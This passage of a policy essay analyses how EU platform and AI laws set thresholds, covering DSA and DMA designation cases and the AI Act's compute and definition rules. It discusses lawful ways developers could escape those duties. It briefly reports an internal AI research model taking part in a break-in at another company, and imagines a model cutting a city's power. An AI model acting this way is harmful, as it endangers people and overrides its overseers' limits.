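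The judgment came on 3 September 2025, 28 months after the designation, and Zalando appealed that November. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds, among them that the court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. That last complaint has some force, because the court in effect held Zalando's lack of data against it. Zalando also said that the lack of a common counting method leads to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law". It still publishes two figures, which the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated in November 2026, gives as 74.5 million for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content.

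Amazon reported more than 45 million users and never disputed the count, but argued that the threshold was unlawful for online marketplaces. In the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), it said that marketplaces cause no "systemic" risk because, unlike banks, they are not interconnected, so problems at one cannot spread to another. The court replied that the DSA is about risks to society, and that a marketplace with tens of millions of customers can spread dangerous products widely.

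Amazon also argued that the legislature could have used qualitative criteria instead of a number alone. The Commission had considered this when it drafted the law and concluded that judging companies case by case would create uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon did not dispute that it would take longer. The court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025, 31 months after the designation. *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reported an appeal the following February.

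Amazon asked the court to suspend its duties to keep a public archive of advertisements and to give users the option of recommendations not based on profiling. A judge suspended the archive duty in September 2023, but the Court of Justice restored it six months later.

Telegram, the messaging service, has had no court case. It reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, four million short of the threshold, and the Commission said it was in touch with the company, according to the Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion for EU tech rules* (2024). The Commission's research department then began its own calculations to check the figure, according to PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count*. heise online's *EU examines stricter classification of Telegram* reports that the talks also covered how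 to define the service, since Telegram combines private messages with public channels. The Commission's list of November 2026 did not include Telegram.

Telegram may really have fewer than 45 million users of the parts of its service that count toward the threshold. But the episode shows that the firm has an advantage because it counts first, and the Commission needs its own estimate before it can overrule a figure below the threshold. The Commission has made its own findings for two pornography sites, which the list gives as "above 45" million for Pornhub and "below 45" for Stripchat. It designated Stripchat in December 2023 and withdrew the designation in May 2025.

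### WhatsApp, ChatGPT and the question of what to count

When the DSA covers only part of a product, the dispute is about which users to count. WhatsApp is a platform because of its Channels feature, which lets organisations broadcast to followers, and not because of its private messaging. Its owner, Meta, reported 46.8 million Channels users in a filing of 14 February 2025, according to The Star's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million* (2025). The European Commission announced WhatsApp's designation on 26 January 2026, more than eleven months later, in *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026).

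ChatGPT is a harder case under the DSA because its drafters did not have chatbots in mind. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can search the web, but it can also answer without doing so. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* compares this figure with the 45 million threshold. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* cites a Commission source who said ChatGPT was like a search engine because it can send the user to a website. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as xAI's chatbot Grok is.

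The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. By then, OpenAI's user figure was 159.1 million. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some users use the search function and that most people use ChatGPT mainly for conversation. It remains open whether the designation covers the chat function. OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and of "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one of those systems. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI could comply fully and still leave the risks of most conversations out of its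 assessment. The two lawyers think the design of the underlying model would be relevant even then, because it affects which sources ChatGPT selects and cites.

### Rebutting a presumption

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a separate EU law on competition, places duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services stand between businesses and their customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion or has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can try to rebut this presumption.

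The Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, on 5 September 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Hearing*, ByteDance relied less on numbers than on the argument that TikTok had not yet gained the entrenched and durable position that the law is concerned with. The General Court agreed to an expedited procedure, refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, and ruled against ByteDance in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) on 17 July 2024, a little over ten months after the designation.

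ByteDance appealed, and 15 judges of the EU's highest court heard the case on 12 May 2026. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that ByteDance's lawyer argued that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms, such as Instagram and Snapchat, so businesses can reach the same people elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok. The Commission could be right even if ByteDance's figure is correct, since the remaining 20% to 30% would include millions of people.

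Apple argued that its five versions of the App Store, for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV, were separate services. Each would then have had its own user count, and the smaller ones would have fallen below the threshold. Apple also claimed that Safari was three web browsers and that only the iPhone version qualified. The Commission treated the App Store as one service and Safari as another, because the versions of each do the same job on different devices.

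On 8 July 2026, 34 months after the designation, the General Court upheld the Commission's decision on the App Store, which JURIST's *EU General Court upholds Apple’s gatekeeper designation under Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes as a central issue in the case. The court refused to consider Apple's complaints about iMessage. The Commission had investigated iMessage and decided not to designate it, so Apple already had what it needed. Companies sometimes rebut the presumption in talks with the Commission, and a list of judgments leaves out those successes.

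| Company | Main argument | Result at the General Court | Months from designation to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | TikTok's position was not entrenched | Lost, appealed | 10 |
| Zalando | It was not an online platform | Lost, appealed | 28 |
| Amazon | Shops pose no systemic risk | Lost, appealed | 31 |
| Apple | Five App Stores, not one | Lost | 34 |

Companies lost all four cases, which took a median of about two and a half years. Correcting the narrowed national definitions in employment and environmental law typically took 13 years. The delay also mattered less because the Commission's reading applied while the companies sued, apart from Amazon's six-month reprieve. While a British or Irish definition was in dispute, the narrow version stayed in force and people went without the protection. The delays that did affect the public came earlier, in the eleven months before the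 Commission designated WhatsApp and the ten before it designated ChatGPT.

The sample is skewed in the Commission's favour because companies sue over being included. A company the Commission has left out, such as Telegram, has no reason to sue, and outsiders would struggle to bring a case.

### What carries over to AI developers

The EU AI Act also sets a numerical threshold, 10^25 operations of training compute, that triggers a presumption, and the developer is again the first to know the number. If the platform cases are a guide, disputes will rarely be about arithmetic. Zalando and the Commission agreed on how many people used the website, and Apple did not need to hide any users. Both companies argued about which users belonged to the regulated service and where that service ended. A developer can raise similar questions about its models, such as whether a new version is a separate model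 with its own compute count.

Firms' classifications will be harder to check for AI than for apps. Regulators can estimate how many people use an app from surveys and web traffic, as the Commission tried to do with Telegram. The records of a training run are on the developer's or its cloud provider's machines, and outside estimates are rough. The Zalando ruling suggests that regulators could count everything a firm can't show to be outside the definition, which would give firms a reason to keep good records.

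The French evidence applies only partly to AI developers. A developer decides in advance how much compute to use, much as an employer decides how many people to hire, so it could stop just below a threshold. A platform has far less control over how many users it has. But more compute makes a model more capable, and a company competing to have the best model would lose much more by stopping short than a French firm loses by staying at 49 workers. Clustering is more plausible among developers just behind the leaders, for whom the last bit of compute is worth less and the duties cost relatively more.

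The experiments are the least applicable evidence, since nobody has run the lease study on people who decide whether an AI model is dangerous. They are still relevant to company safety policies, whose capability thresholds are often worded more like "major part" than "75%". In the lease study, vague terms restrained finance executives who had auditors and courts to worry about. Where a developer interprets its own thresholds and nobody else can overrule it, Molleman and colleagues' finding about wiggle room is the better guide. Outside evaluators could change that if they had a say in how the terms are interpreted.

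The comparison is least reassuring on timing. About fifteen months will separate OpenAI's report of 120 million search users from the start of its duties in January 2027. A search engine or a shop will still exist by then, so the duties will apply, though late. An AI developer may have replaced a model more than once in that time, and a ruling on whether the old model met the definition would come too late to protect anyone from it.

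## The defined terms that trigger frontier duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in June 2024, sets two layers of duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The basic layer, mostly documentation, applies to all of them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, as the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains.

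Who owes these duties, and when, depends on seven defined terms. The July 2026 amendments changed none of them, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text of the Act as amended.

| Term | Core of the wording | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | "displays significant generality" and performs many distinct tasks competently | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content |
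| Systemic risk | A risk specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Provider | Whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name | Who owes the duties |
| Placing on the market | First supply on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Whether the duties apply at all |
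| Serious incident | A failure of "an AI system" that leads to death or other listed harms | Reports to the authorities |
| Research exclusions | Models built for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, and work done before release | Removes the Act entirely |
| Open-source exemption | A free licence, with the model's weights, architecture and usage information public | Removes the documentation duties |

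The developer interprets each term first, when it decides whether to tell anyone about a model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, interprets it next, and the CJEU makes the final decision if a case reaches it. The Commission published its interpretation in guidelines in July 2025. They are not binding but will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which tracks the Commission's guidance up to July 2026, lists no newer version.

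### What makes a model general-purpose

The Act's definition contains no number, so the guidelines set a threshold. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's help desk for the Act explains that training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes this much computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so training a billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens also takes about 10^23.

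The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final version raised it to 10^23, which freed some small models from the presumption before it applied to them. The threshold is only indicative, so a model below it still qualifies if it is general enough, and in exceptional cases a model above it may not qualify.

The narrowest plausible reading of "general-purpose AI model" relies on the words "wide range of distinct tasks". A company could train a large model only to find security holes in software, or only to design proteins, and argue that this is one task. Such a model might be more dangerous than a chatbot, but under this reading the systemic-risk rules would not cover it, because only general-purpose models can have systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) calls this "an odd outcome for Europe's flagship AI safety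 regulation". The reading doesn't help the companies with the strongest models today, since those models write both essays and software.

### Systemic risk and the line at 10^25

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact (European Commission, *Article 51*, official text as of 27 July 2026). The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models.

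The compute threshold is tied to a relative test, since high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the best on record. On the narrowest reading, only models as capable as the current leaders qualify. A model trained with 2×10^25 operations that led the field one year could then stop qualifying two years later, without having changed, because its rivals had improved.

A developer can use this argument to rebut the presumption. The procedure runs as follows:

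1. The developer estimates the compute before it starts a large training run.
2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25, or of learning that the model will pass it.
3. With the notification it may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks, in the words of ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The obvious evidence is a set of test results well behind those of the leading models.
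4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments, and may set conditions for looking at them again.

Developers generally can't rebut the classification by pointing to their safety measures. A model that could help someone build a weapon is still classified as having systemic risk even if the developer has trained it to refuse, because the classification depends on what the model could do without those safeguards. The duties apply from the moment the model qualifies and end only when the Commission accepts the rebuttal, so delay works against the company, as it does under the rules for large platforms.

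The Commission has read the Act more narrowly than its text for models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute went into it, and Article 52 requires the developer of such a model to notify the Commission. Yet the Commission does not expect developers below the threshold to notify it or comply with the safety duties unless it has designated their model. This spares small companies from comparing their models with the leading ones, but it shifts the responsibility for identifying qualifying models from developers to the Commission. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and may consider factors such as how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use.

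The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers in the original law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Slaughter and May expects that notifications could inundate the Commission as models become more powerful, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

Critics would rather replace the compute threshold than raise it. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) doubt that training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary sign of risk, given how quickly small specialised models are improving. Amazon and Microsoft were among those that supported the project at their think tank, CERRE, but the guidelines also call compute "an imperfect proxy".

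### Counting the operations

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on about 13 trillion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb, this pretraining takes 8×10^24 operations. The developer also uses an older model to write artificial training text, which takes 1.5×10^24 operations. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, and this takes another 1×10^24 operations.

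| What the developer counts | Total operations | Presumed to have systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.05×10^25 | Yes |
| Everything except the synthetic data | 9.0×10^24 | No |
| Everything except the reinforcement learning | 9.5×10^24 | No |
| Pretraining only | 8.0×10^24 | No |

The model is the same in all four rows. The top row is correct under the European Commission's reading, which treats whatever a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of that model. The compute spent on reinforcement learning therefore counts. The compute spent on generating synthetic data also counts, but only if the data are not publicly accessible.

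That condition lets a developer escape the presumption by publishing its synthetic text, which would lower the total to 9×10^24. The condition makes sense for developers who use datasets that somebody else has put online, and the Commission may not have meant it to cover a company that publishes its own data to get under the threshold. The help desk's wording does not distinguish the two cases. Few companies would give their rivals a dataset that took 1.5×10^24 operations to generate just to avoid some duties, but a company that already releases its models openly would lose little.

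Estimation error also matters when a model is this close to the threshold. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* (2025), a summary for AI safety researchers of the draft guidelines, reports that the draft accepted estimates within 5% when developers calculated compute from their hardware. An estimate 5% too low would put the example model at 9.98×10^24, just under the threshold. The draft also excluded compute used for research and testing, which would give the developer a reason to call part of the reinforcement learning an experiment.

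The Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from the same large pretraining run as one model, whatever their names. A developer therefore cannot reset the compute count by calling an upgrade a new model. If it released the example model at 9.5×10^24 operations and added the reinforcement learning a month later, it would have to notify the Commission then.

The same rule also helps developers delay compliance. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. A version released today that descends from an older run counts as the older model, so it may still have no duties under these rules. Outsiders often can't check this, because it may depend on technical details that the developer keeps private.

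### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission reads "provider" to cover more than the company that built the original model. A company that modifies somebody else's model, for example by training it further, also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, trained with 1.05×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 3.5×10^24 FLOP, so a company that added 3.4×10^24 normally would not become the provider of the modified model.

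Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that modifiers may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets a fallback compute threshold. For an original model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24.

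The two thresholds are almost equal in the example, but they are far apart for larger models. Suppose the original model took 10^26 operations to train. A modifier that knows this figure becomes a provider when its modification uses about 3.3×10^25 operations, while one that doesn't know it becomes a provider at a tenth of that. Modifiers therefore have a reason to find out the figure, and the original developer can hold them to the lower threshold by keeping it secret.

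Small modifications can also add up. If three unrelated companies in turn each added 3×10^24 operations to the example model, the total would reach 1.95×10^25, nearly double the original, though none of the three would have passed the one-third line. The fraction is only an indicator, so the Commission could still find that one of them had made a significant change, but it would have to look at each case. The Commission believes that few current modifications reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

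The original developer can also narrow its role. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, if another company puts a product containing the model on the EU market, the developer keeps its duties unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU.

### Models that stay inside the company

"Placing on the market" means the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A free download can count. A company that reserves its best model for its own staff doesn't seem to supply it to anyone.

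The Act's wording gives such a company further arguments. For AI systems, meaning finished products with a model inside, the Act has a parallel term, "putting into service", which includes supply "for own use in the Union". It has no such term for general-purpose models, and for these Article 2 applies the Act only to those who place them on the market. On the narrowest reading, the drafters knew how to cover a company's own use and chose to do so only for systems. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development work on models before they reach the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for such work before release.

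The European Commission disagrees and regards internal use as placing a model on the market, at least where the use is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. Its 2024 document also relies on recital 97, which exempts some purely internal uses, but not those of models with systemic risk. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot add a duty that the articles do not contain.

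The notification rule partly supports the Commission's position. A developer must notify once it knows that a model will pass 10^25, which may be months before any release, so at least one duty can begin while the model is still in training. But only a provider has to notify, and the Act defines a provider as one who places a model on the market, so the argument still depends on what "places on the market" means.

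Much would then depend on the meaning of "essential". If a laboratory used an unreleased model to write most of the code and run most of the experiments for its next public model, the Commission could call the unreleased model essential to the public one. The laboratory could reply that its engineers would have built the public model without it, only more slowly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, took up the question after OpenAI reported that an internal research model had played the largest confirmed part in a break-in at another AI company. She considers it especially important if AI systems come to build their own successors, since much of that work would happen in-house.

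### What counts as a serious incident

Of the seven terms, "serious incident" has the most demanding wording. The failure must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

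Suppose a model gets into a power company's network and cuts off a city's electricity for two days. The developer could argue that the disruption, though serious, was not irreversible because the power came back. It would still have to report the incident if the outage killed a hospital patient or caused major damage to a factory. If engineers stopped the model an hour before it cut the power, the definition might not cover the event, since it requires harm that has already happened. Reports of near misses are often the most useful to a regulator, because the company can describe what went wrong before anyone is hurt.

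The definition also refers to "an AI system" and not to a model, so a developer whose model misbehaves in a laboratory test might claim that no system was involved. This argument is weak because the Act defines a system broadly enough to include most test setups, in which a model receives inputs and acts on an environment.

The item on fundamental rights, by contrast, broadens the reporting duty. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a model that copies personal records without permission could trigger a report even if nobody is visibly harmed. Much of the practical scope of incident reporting may depend on this item.

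Developers must report serious incidents involving a general-purpose model to the authorities only if the model is classified as posing systemic risk. Meyers and colleagues note that developers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duties after release and need not tell the companies that use their models about serious incidents. In the worked example, the developer's decision to publish its synthetic data would therefore also determine whether it had to report serious incidents to the authorities.

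### Three tiers of avoision

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies avoision tactics that companies might try under the AI Act. It includes only tactics that are lawful, run against the Act's intent and benefit the company, and sorts them by how much of the Act a company would escape.

- Scope: the company arranges things so that the Act does not apply to it. It might, for example, have a person outside the EU pass on a system's advice, and argue that the human decision reaches Europe and the AI output does not. The paper's historical parallel is seed producers who turned to radiation and chemicals when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops.
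- Exemptions: the company accepts that the Act covers AI like its own but claims an exemption for research or open source. Japan went on killing about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from international whaling rules.
- Categories: the company accepts the Act but seeks a lighter class, such as a model without systemic risk. Chrysler shaped a car so that American environmental rules would treat it as a light truck.

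Yew and colleagues wrote when the Act was new and there was little avoision to observe, so these are hypotheses. Two of them concern the most capable models and can be compared with the Act's text.

One way to avoid the duties is "FLOP-gaming", which means keeping a model's compute count under 10^25. The paper expects companies to build efficient small models, to distil large models into smaller ones, and to spread training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". The Commission's counting rule supports the prediction about distillation, because it includes the compute that produced those outputs but not the compute that trained the teacher. Suppose training the teacher took 10^26 operations, producing the outputs took 1×10^24 and training the student took 2×10^24. The student's count is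 3×10^24, less than a third of the threshold, although training the teacher used about 33 times that amount. If the student performs as well as the leading models, only a designation by the Commission would bring it under the safety duties.

The prediction about training scattered across many devices is weaker. Developers may estimate compute from a model's architecture, which requires only the number of parameters and the amount of training data. A developer knows both, however many devices it uses, so it would struggle to persuade the Commission that it did not know roughly how much compute it had used.

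The other hypothesis is that companies will present commercial work as research. Yew and colleagues focus on the exemption for AI whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. That exemption alone would do little for a large AI company, because a model that also drafts the firm's emails or writes its production code has more than one purpose. The paper gives too little weight to the exclusion for work before release, which has no "sole purpose" condition and lasts as long as the company keeps the model off the market.

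The two tactics are more effective together. A company could train a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP, never release it, and sell only a student model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP. On the narrowest readings, neither model would carry the safety duties, because the company never placed the teacher on the market and the student is below the compute threshold. On the Commission's reading, this would probably fail, because the student could not exist without the teacher, which makes the teacher essential to a product on the EU market. The outcome would therefore depend on how broadly the AI Office, and eventually the CJEU, interprets "placing on the market".

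Yew and colleagues also expect "open-washing", in which a company claims the open-source exemption without sharing much of value. This matters less for the strongest models, because the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. For other models, it waives the documentation duties, but developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. However, the developer in the worked example could avoid most of its duties by publishing its synthetic data, if that took the model below 10^25, and then releasing the model under a free licence.

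### Central supervision and what national law still decides

Most of the disputes over directives began with a national statute that gave an EU term a narrower meaning. That cannot happen in the same way under the AI Act, because it is a regulation and a national parliament's own definition of "general-purpose AI model" would not change the Act's. The AI Office supervises the developers of these models for the whole Union. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

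This removes the most familiar way to narrow a term but also weakens one of the safeguards. In the older cases, the Commission, as an outsider, could take a state to court over its wording. For these models, the Commission publishes the interpretation, supervises the companies and can change the compute threshold. If it reads a term too narrowly, no other authority has the job of suing it. Parliament and the member states' governments can object to a delegated act, but they have no veto over guidelines. Gao lists three channels for outsiders: a complaints tool for the public, another for companies that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. A complaint can alert the AI Office to a model but doesn't oblige it to reach a particular conclusion.

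A state's reading can still matter around the edges. The Act leaves several questions to national law or national authorities:

- Who supervises high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. States had to name a single contact point by August 2025, but only eight had reported one by March 2026, according to Gao. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a larger role where a system runs on its developer's own model.
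- What national security requires. The Act leaves the states' powers in this field alone and does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes. A government could therefore try to put a system outside the Act by describing its use as security work.
- Whether police may use live facial recognition in public places. The Act allows it for certain searches and threats, and each state decides whether to permit it at all.
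- Whether workers get more protection than the Act gives them when employers use AI.

National definitions can still change what an EU regulation allows, as the AI Act's rule on facial recognition shows. Police may use the technology to find a suspect only for listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. A parliament that raised the maximum for a listed crime from three years to four would widen the police's powers under the Act without mentioning AI.

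National courts may also have to interpret the terms for general-purpose models. Suppose a software company buys access to a model under a contract in which the seller promises that the model has no systemic risk, and later sues, claiming the promise was false. The judge would have to decide what "systemic risk" means, and could consult the Commission's non-binding guidelines or refer the question to the CJEU. A private lawsuit like this could produce a binding interpretation even if the AI Office never opened a case against the developer.

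## The AI Act in practice since 2025

The AI Act has a short record in practice. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025 and its duties for model developers in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a model developer until August 2026. The largest change in that time came when the EU legislature amended the Act before its rules for high-risk AI systems had taken effect.

### New dates and a lasting exemption

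A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or policing. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that EU safety law covers and that an outside body must check before sale. Makers of high-risk systems must test them, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee them.

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, according to its preamble. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it took effect on 27 July.

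| Rule | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking by AI generators already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | None | December 2026 |

The postponement also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its maker significantly changes the design after the start date. Under the amended law's preamble, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type. A company that sells its first CV-screening program in November 2027 could go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the rules. The delay gives companies 16 more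 months to make that first sale. Afterwards, the company is the first to decide whether an update is a "significant change" that triggers the rules.

Some critics wanted the legislature to loosen the Act much further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". That is a fair description of most Annex III rules, which will take effect late but largely unchanged. It is less accurate for machinery.

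### Machinery leaves the directly applicable rules

Annex I lists the product safety laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, on top of the product's own safety law. For products under Section B, almost none of them do, and the EU has to write similar requirements into the product law instead.

Parliament wanted to move every Section A law to Section B, and the Council resisted, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus deal reached*. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that the talks collapsed over this on 28 April 2026. Both sides had already agreed on the new dates. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reported a deal on 7 May. The union federation industriAll Europe had counted twelve laws in the original proposal, including those on machinery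 and protective equipment, but only the machinery law moved to Section B.

Industry argued that manufacturers faced double regulation. The maker of a robotic saw, for example, would have had to show under two laws that the same blade was safe, with two sets of documents. Germany backed Parliament's position for this reason, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law.

The unions replied that the Act already let manufacturers avoid duplication. Its text did allow a company to combine its AI checks with its existing risk and quality procedures. Manufacturers had little guidance on how to do this, and the Commission has until August 2027 to publish it, but moving machinery out of the Act was a drastic way to solve that problem.

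The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected the day after the deal, in a statement that Estonia's union confederation, EAKL, republished as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). Ståhl and Romani (2026) later explained the objection with an example in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. A forklift uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver has to stop the vehicle. No log exists that would let the driver or a safety representative find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself had failed.

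The Commission must now write such safeguards into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which have to apply by 2 August 2028 and provide "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani call the period until then a legal limbo, but the gap comes from the postponement, since a medical device with an AI component also has no high-risk duties under the Act before that date. Protection for machinery and medical devices will differ from August 2028 if the Commission is late or its rules are weaker. The Commission could well be late, since late standards were one reason for the postponement.

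The Commission's delegated acts must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They need not reflect Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. Older health and safety law still requires employers to consult staff about new technology, but in more general terms.

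When the legislature moved machinery to Section B, it kept the high-risk classification but removed most of the duties that came with it. The forklift's brake is still a "safety component" and the AI in it is still high-risk, so the move did not narrow a definition.

### "Safety component"

The same law did change the definition of "safety component". The old wording covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The legislature kept both parts and added that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, convenience and similar purposes. Another brings such a system back under the definition if its failure would endanger health and safety.

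Suppose a manufacturer sells software that slows forklifts in busy aisles and advertises it as a way to prevent queues and save battery. Drivers come to rely on it near pedestrians. Then it fails, and a forklift enters a crowded aisle at full speed. The manufacturer could argue that the software was only for efficiency and that the driver still had a brake. An inspector could reply that the failure endangered people. The inspector has the better argument, because the exception for dangerous failures overrides the exclusion for efficiency software, but it is unclear from the text whether a failure still counts as dangerous if the driver could have braked.

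The preamble goes further than the articles. EU lawmakers wrote there that the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, and that the provider determines a system's intended purpose. A company can therefore influence the classification through its product description. I think the new definition is only modestly narrower, since the rule on dangerous failures should catch most of the systems that matter.

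AI-assisted braking is still covered, because its whole purpose is to prevent collisions. Ståhl and Romani warn that a further narrowing could put it outside the definition. During the talks, industriAll Europe told Parliament's lead negotiator that a tighter definition risked "de facto deregulation". After the deal, it concluded that "when industrial lobbying intensifies, workers' rights and occupational safety protections become negotiable". The definition will also determine which machine components the Commission's future rules cover.

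The amendments also make it harder for the public to check how companies classify their own systems. A provider may conclude that a system with a use listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. The provider must still register the system in a public database and name the exception it relies on, but it no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. It must keep its full assessment on file, and authorities can request it.

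### National laws

Most member states missed the deadline for naming a contact point. This resembles late transposition of a directive and is little evidence of how states interpret the Act's definitions. Because the high-risk rules were postponed, most states have not yet had to decide which systems count as high-risk.

National laws implementing the Act mainly name authorities and set penalties, because the Act's definitions apply directly. Italy's AI law, in force since October 2025, defines an AI system by reference to the Act. States will also supervise fewer systems than planned, because the AI Office now has sole charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. Previously, the same company had to have made both the model and the system. A company therefore can't move a system to a national regulator just by having a subsidiary build it.

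Hungary is the clearest test of how a state might use a narrow reading of the AI Act. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law allowing authorities to ban events such as the Budapest Pride march and police to use facial recognition to identify attendees, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with a few exceptions that don't include identifying people for attending a banned march. The Act counts identification as "real-time" if it happens "without a significant delay". This includes short delays, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but the Act doesn't set a limit in minutes. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices suggest that a delay is significant, at the latest, when the person has probably left the place.

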